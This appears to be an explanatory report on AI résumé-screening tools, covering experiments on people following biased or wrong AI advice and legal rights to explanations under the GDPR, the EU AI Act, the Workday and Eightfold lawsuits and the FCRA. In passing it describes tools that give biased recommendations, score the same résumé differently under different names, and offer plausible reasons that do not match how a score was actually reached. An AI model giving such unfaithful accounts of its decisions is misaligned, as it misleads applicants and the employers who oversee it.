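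| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even-handed | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately for White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Always for White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately for the other men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
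| Always for the other men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from them. Participants resisted slightly, and only when the bias was total. Thinking the advice was poor gave them limited protection against it. When the advice always favoured the other candidates, participants who called it poor were still 44.6% less likely to choose the White candidates for well-paid jobs.

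The experiment shows that people pass on a bias they have no particular reason to notice, but not that they would accept advice that the résumés contradict. With four equally good candidates and three places, someone has to miss out, and using a recommendation to break the tie is not obviously a mistake. Wilson and colleagues also dropped the 15% of trials in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, whom the advice never recommended, and this removed some of the decisions that went against the advice.

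The participants were also not recruiters. In an exploratory analysis, hiring experience made no detectable difference, but most participants who had any had only a little.

The University of Washington's press release, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), mentions a possible remedy. Bias dropped by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to detect unconscious associations. The paper describes this drop only as a trend, and none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

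An earlier experiment gives some reason to think that the effect depends on the model. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) collected 38,400 judgements from online workers who had advice from three kinds of text classifier. People were not always more likely to follow more accurate advice, and where they followed it less, their decisions were less accurate but also less biased.

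### Explanations beside wrong advice

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on whether people can spot advice that is plainly wrong. The 1,403 participants each judged 16 two-page résumés for the job of head of quality management at a car company. A list of criteria determined who was suitable, so every decision was either right or wrong. Some participants also saw the result of a supposed pre-screening, which was correct for 75% of the résumés.

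The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. In the last two columns, the figures combine participants who received explanations with those who didn't.

| People tested | Explanation tested | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 68.2 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| HR employees | None | 68.2 | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| Students | Heatmap | 70.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| Students, no time limit | Heatmap | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
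| Students | Bar for each criterion | 72.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

People didn't follow wrong advice blindly, since they still got more than half of those cases right. But it did more harm than correct advice did good. For the HR employees, correct advice added 3.2 points and wrong advice took away 12.3. If a is the share of advice that is correct, they break even when

3.2a = 12.3(1 − a)

which gives a = 0.79. Advice that was right 75% of the time was therefore slightly worse than none, although the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The same sum for the students in the last row gives 0.65. These are rough figures, but they put the accuracy that a screening tool needs in the same region as the accuracy that models achieved on yes-or-no criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

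The heatmaps coloured the résumé words that supposedly most influenced the system's advice. They didn't significantly improve decisions or reduce reliance on wrong advice, even when participants had unlimited time.

The bars are closer to what a pipeline would record. Each bar showed how fully the applicant met one criterion, in green if fully and in red otherwise. Participants could check any bar against the résumé, or notice when every bar was green but the verdict was still "unsuitable". Overall accuracy was 74.3% with the bars and 72.6% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

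When the advice was wrong, participants who saw the bars were more confident in their own decisions, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars may have helped some people see the error and overrule it with more conviction. But accuracy on wrong advice didn't rise significantly, as it should have if that were the main effect. Some people may instead have felt surer of a wrong answer because it came with a chart.

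Only students tested the explanations. The HR employees took part in one experiment, which compared advice from an AI system with advice from a colleague and included no explanations.

In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) tested explanations on 410 HR managers in Germany. The managers first saw a copy of a real product's dashboard, in which the top-ranked applicant had a grade of A but a much lower skill match than some applicants ranked below. They then saw a second version that added one of three explanations: the features that had influenced the ranking, a what-if example, or the general ranking criteria.

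All three additions raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard for qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 points. Kalff and Simbeck tested the managers' understanding by asking them to mark five statements about the dashboard as true, false or impossible to determine. The list of influential features barely changed the scores of managers with low or medium knowledge of AI, and the what-if example lowered the average score of those with the least knowledge from 2.93 to 2.36 out of 5.

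Only managers who rated their own knowledge of AI highly clearly improved, from 1.98 to 3.35, when they saw the influential features. Guessing would average 1.67, so this group had started not far above chance, and lower than comparable managers in the other groups. Kalff and Simbeck warn that some of the gain may come from this unusually low starting point. The statements also tested whether managers could read the dashboard, which is easier than noticing that its advice is wrong.

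### What a longer record adds

A pipeline that saves its steps gives a reviewer more places to catch a mistake, such as the false reason "no leadership experience" in Amira Haddad's file. Talenteria's sorting errors and its marking of the programming question were just as easy to spot. Research that Cecil and colleagues cite suggests that people use explanations when they make checking easier, which favours short claims linked to their source passages.

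Each step also adds text to read. Two extra minutes per applicant adds up to nearly seven hours for 200 applicants, and employers buy these tools to save time. Even a careful reader with a complete list of an applicant's real qualifications can miss errors, as Takano found when he reviewed rewritten résumés.

It is unclear whether extra time would help people notice wrong advice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruiters' manual searches on a real recruitment platform with automatic matching and a mixture of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer to women and men than the automatic ones, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. In Cecil and colleagues' study, however, removing the time limit did little to protect students from wrong advice. Both findings may be right, because fairness across a list and accuracy on a single résumé are different outcomes.

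The third effect of a longer record is that it gives people more reasons to believe the score. The HR managers' higher ratings and the students' greater confidence suggest this, but the experiments used heatmaps and bars, not written reasons from a language model. Unlike a chart, a paragraph about a candidate's "limited leadership experience" contains an argument, so it might persuade people more or give them more to disagree with.

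Some errors don't show up in any single record. Privacy International had to submit the same résumé repeatedly to discover that its score varied. The bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment was a pattern across recommendations, and a single recommendation of a qualified White man over an equally qualified Black man contained nothing false. A recruiter who reviews applications one at a time would have trouble noticing either problem, even if she could read the intermediate texts.

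Employers could measure how often their own recruiters catch errors that a record does contain. They could plant mistakes in the saved steps of some test files, such as leaving a certificate out of the extracted facts or replacing "supported" with "led". One group of recruiters would see only the score and the reasons, a second would see the full record, and a third would see the full record with each claim linked to the résumé. Employers could then test the designers' claim on recruiters by comparing how many mistakes each group found, how long they took and how often they rejected correct scores. Cecil and colleagues tested a partial version of this, using bars with no links to the source text and students as the reviewers.

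## Laws and lawsuits that demand reasons for a hiring score

A recruiter who doubts a score can open the candidate's file, but a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection and needs the law to learn more. European law gives her a right to an explanation in some cases. In the United States, the law mostly gives her grounds to sue, and either side can then use the tool's record as evidence.

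### An explanation that contradicted the score

Europe's leading judgment on explaining automated scores arose from a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given some of her socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which could hardly be the assessment that led to the refusal.

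The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. If what the company had told CK, the person it assessed, didn't match the real assessment, it had to explain how it had reached the real one.

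The word "actually" sets a standard close to faithfulness. A plausible post-hoc rationale that is unrelated to how the tool produced the score would not meet it. The judgment concerns credit, but the GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as another example of the decisions the regulation addresses.

The Court of Justice also ruled that a company can't just hand over a complex formula or "the detailed description of all the steps", because neither is concise and intelligible enough. An employer that sent Amira Haddad its pipeline's entire log would therefore still owe her an explanation. The log would help the employer write one, because it contains what each call received, and Haddad is entitled to know which of her personal data the tool used.

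For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. An employer could take that answer straight from Haddad's rubric, where a year of leading a team would have raised her score from 6 to 10. If a model had set the score directly, the employer would need to run a counterfactual test.

The employer also chooses which change to report. Suppose the tool gives her résumé a 6 under the name Haddad and a 7 under the name Hughes. The employer could truthfully tell her how much leadership would have raised her score and never mention the name. Her name is also personal data, so she could argue that the explanation should cover it if the scoring call received it, but the judgment doesn't settle whether it must.

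An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to get much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check whether the stated rule fitted other people's results. The Court of Justice did not make the list a minimum requirement, and said other people's data should go to a court or regulator, which would decide how much CK could see.

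All this applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer may reply that a recruiter made the decision, but that isn't always enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A recruiter who advances a tool's choices "almost blindly", as one described doing to Surati and colleagues, might struggle to show that she made the decision.

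### Whether the AI Act's right to an explanation has started

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Its Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and employers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These articles describe what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but don't require a hiring tool to save its intermediate texts or reasons. An employer that logged only the time, the résumé and the score could argue that it had complied, but an auditor would learn far less from those logs than from a record of the full pipeline.

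The Act also has its own right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets someone seriously affected by a decision ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter make the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore add little to the GDPR in practice. It could matter more in hiring, because recruiters usually make the final choice.

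The right's start date is harder to establish. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include the logging duties. It does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their old dates. On paper, then, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

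In practice, Article 86 may not help anyone a private employer has rejected. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in one of the postponed sections. An applicant could argue that the Act already lists hiring tools as a high-risk use, and that lawmakers could have explicitly postponed her right under Article 86 if they had wanted to.

A second provision is a bigger obstacle for her. Under the European Union's amended transition rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027, the postponed date, "only if" the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Operators include employers that use a system. If so, an employer using one of today's tools does not have to give an explanation under Article 86 until the vendor makes such a change. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. No court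 appears to have ruled on this, but the text seems to favour the employer.

A lot may then depend on what counts as a significant change. A vendor with monthly releases, such as Talenteria, could describe a switch to a new model as routine maintenance. An applicant could reply that the switch changes who gets an interview, and stored scores from before and after it would help her show this.

### Workday and the employer's own settings

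In the United States, the best-known lawsuit over hiring software is about discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Mobley is Black, over 40 and disabled, and that he says the rejections often came within minutes. The applicants suing Workday allege discrimination based on age, race, sex and disability. Workday denies this and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications". No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

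One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an applicant's résumé with those in the job posting. Strydom (2026) writes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the tool reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. An employer that kept only the rating "fair" could not tell Mobley which skills had affected it.

In July 2024 the court let the applicants sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its tools. Workday's tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others. The court contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who takes no part in the hiring when an employer uses the spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40. In May 2025 the court allowed a nationwide age claim for applicants aged 40 and over. As Strydom explains, the claim covers only applications that went through Workday's AI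 because the employer had turned those features on. It excludes people screened only on criteria the employer chose.

A pipeline record could help apply this distinction, although a single row of a rubric may involve both the employer and the vendor. The employer decided that a year of leading a team was worth four points, and the vendor's model marked Haddad as not having one. An unfair rule would trace back to the employer, and a wrong mark to the vendor's model. If the tool returned only a 6, the two sides would be left to argue over which of them had caused the rejection. The court has deferred the similar question of whether employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms caused any difference between groups.

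The main legal theory behind the age claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. One applicant's file can't show this, however detailed it is, but many files together might. Suppose 100 of 400 applicants over 40 pass a screening, compared with 180 of 400 younger ones. If the employer has stored the marks for each criterion, someone can check whether the gap of 20 percentage points comes from one of them, such as recent use of a particular program, and then ask whether the job requires it.

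The record can also help with claims about proxies, which are features that stand in for a protected trait. On 22 June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed a claim that Workday's software flags signs of disability such as gaps in employment. In a pipeline, a reviewer could check whether the extraction step passed on a gap, but not whether the gap affected a score that the model set directly.

The records may be hard to obtain. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday keeps in separate accounts that it cannot freely access. The court also ruled that Workday's bias testing of Candidate Skills Match is privileged, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Such tests could provide the causal evidence that an individual record lacks. Strydom sensibly concludes that employers will need their own evidence.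 On 9 March 2027 the court will hear the applicants' request to run the case as a full class action.

### Is a match score a credit report?

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed on 20 January 2026, two applicants sued the company whose researchers wrote the example prompt with undeclared weights. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which regulates companies that supply reports on people to lenders, landlords and employers. They say Eightfold produces "hidden credit reports", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

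The complaint alleges that Eightfold compiled applicants' personal data without the required disclosures or consent, and labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone had read their applications. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists a federal case number, so the case has evidently moved from the state court where it began. No court appears to have decided whether the Act covers such scores.

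If it does, applicants could dispute errors in a report while they still had a chance of getting the job, which a discrimination claim doesn't let them do. The complaint argues that an employer must warn an applicant and give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. In Europe, CK had to litigate for years just to learn what kind of explanation the law entitled her to.

Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) suggests a test that can be applied to each step of a pipeline. The more a tool goes beyond organising facts such as job titles and dates, and produces inferences or scores about a person's qualities, the stronger the argument that its output is a consumer report. An extraction step that copied out Haddad's two jobs would be less likely to count as one than a scoring step that rated her "hireability" or a justification step that called her a weak leader. Splitting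 the work could therefore show a court which outputs are judgments, but it wouldn't remove those judgments from the report that the employer receives.

*AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* mentions two possible defences for Eightfold: an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with the person, and an argument that a vendor like Eightfold isn't a consumer reporting agency. An employer that built the same pipeline for its own use would have a stronger argument, because no outside company would be supplying it with a report. Haddad's right to see her score could then depend on who built the tool, which has little to do with whether the score was correct.

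A right to dispute inaccuracies is also more useful against factual errors than against labels and ratings. If the extraction step left out an applicant's certificate, she can prove the error with a copy. A label such as "introvert" is much harder to refute, and so is a 3 out of 5 for leadership, unless the employer has written down what a 3 means.

### One rejected candidate under four laws

Suppose the employer requires at least 7 points and each law below applies. Haddad scores 6, and a recruiter confirms the rejection. The tool has stored the extracted facts, the four criteria and their points, the marks with quotations, the rule for adding up the marks, and the recruiter's name and the time of the decision.

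| Law | What Haddad needs | What the record could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Her four marks, the points for each and the effect of the missing one | Whether her name influenced a mark |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | That a model set the marks, a program added them and a recruiter confirmed the result | What the recruiter was thinking when she agreed |
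| US discrimination law | Evidence of unequal treatment or unequal effect | Which criteria the employer set, and how other applicants did on them | What the tool would have done with the same résumé under another name |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A copy of the report and a chance to correct it | The facts and quotations that she can compare with her résumé | Whether a rating with no definition is inaccurate |

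The recruiter's entry could matter more than it appears to because it is evidence of whether she considered each applicant. The employer will struggle to argue that she did if the times show that she confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes. A record that she spent five minutes on Haddad's file and added a note would support the employer.

The record also lets Haddad find a mistake without knowing its cause. Suppose she wrote on her résumé that she ran a department for fourteen months while its head was away, but the model marked leadership as absent. She can point to the line and ask for the four points. However, she couldn't tell from her own file whether the model missed such lines more often for applicants with Arabic names. To find out, her lawyer would need many applicants' files, or permission to run the tool with the names changed.

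### When a convincing reason is false

Employers in Europe take a risk if they give a reasonable-sounding explanation because it seems safer than giving none. The GDPR requires an explanation of what actually happened. In CK's case, the company's account of its method might have satisfied her if the score that came with it hadn't contradicted the refusal.

Employers in the United States face a different risk, because a jury may treat a false reason as evidence of discrimination. The US Supreme Court held this in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an age discrimination case, provided the worker has also made out a basic case. Suppose an employer tells Todd Baker that it rejected him for his outdated résumé format, and his lawyer then learns from Tamika Williams's file that the tool accepted her with an identical résumé. The stated reason would be difficult to defend. The employer could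 say that it had honestly repeated the tool's reason, and a jury might believe that. This defense would be less persuasive if the employer knew that such reasons often leave out what changed a decision and had never tested its own tool.

A false reason can also cost an applicant her claim, because the time limit may pass while she challenges the wrong point.

Better records help applicants' lawyers as well as employers, so a cautious employer has a motive to keep fewer records. In California, however, employment regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including data that results from using a system. Extracted facts and marks on individual criteria seem to qualify. But the rule only covers keeping data, so it doesn't require a tool to produce separate marks.

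### Trade secrets and cost

Vendors argue that explaining a score would reveal their methods. Dun & Bradstreet made this argument, and Austrian law supported it by generally denying people access when it would compromise a business secret. The Court of Justice rejected this general exclusion. A company that claims a secret has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The objection still has some merit, since competitors could copy a well-tested prompt or set of weights, and applicants who knew the exact criteria could write their résumés to match. It is much weaker for the marks on Haddad's own application and the lines quoted from her résumé. If the record is in separate parts, an employer can disclose those and keep the prompt confidential.

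European Union lawmakers have already accepted the argument about cost once, in an amendment that delayed the compliance date. The amendment says that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. It presents the delay as a change in timing that should leave the level of protection the same.

Storing a pipeline's text is easy, but testing it can take thousands of runs. To find out whether a name affects one applicant's score, an employer that runs two versions of her résumé twenty times each needs 40 runs. Testing that single feature for 200 applicants takes 8,000 runs. An employer could reasonably test a sample of applicants in advance and investigate individual cases when someone complains.
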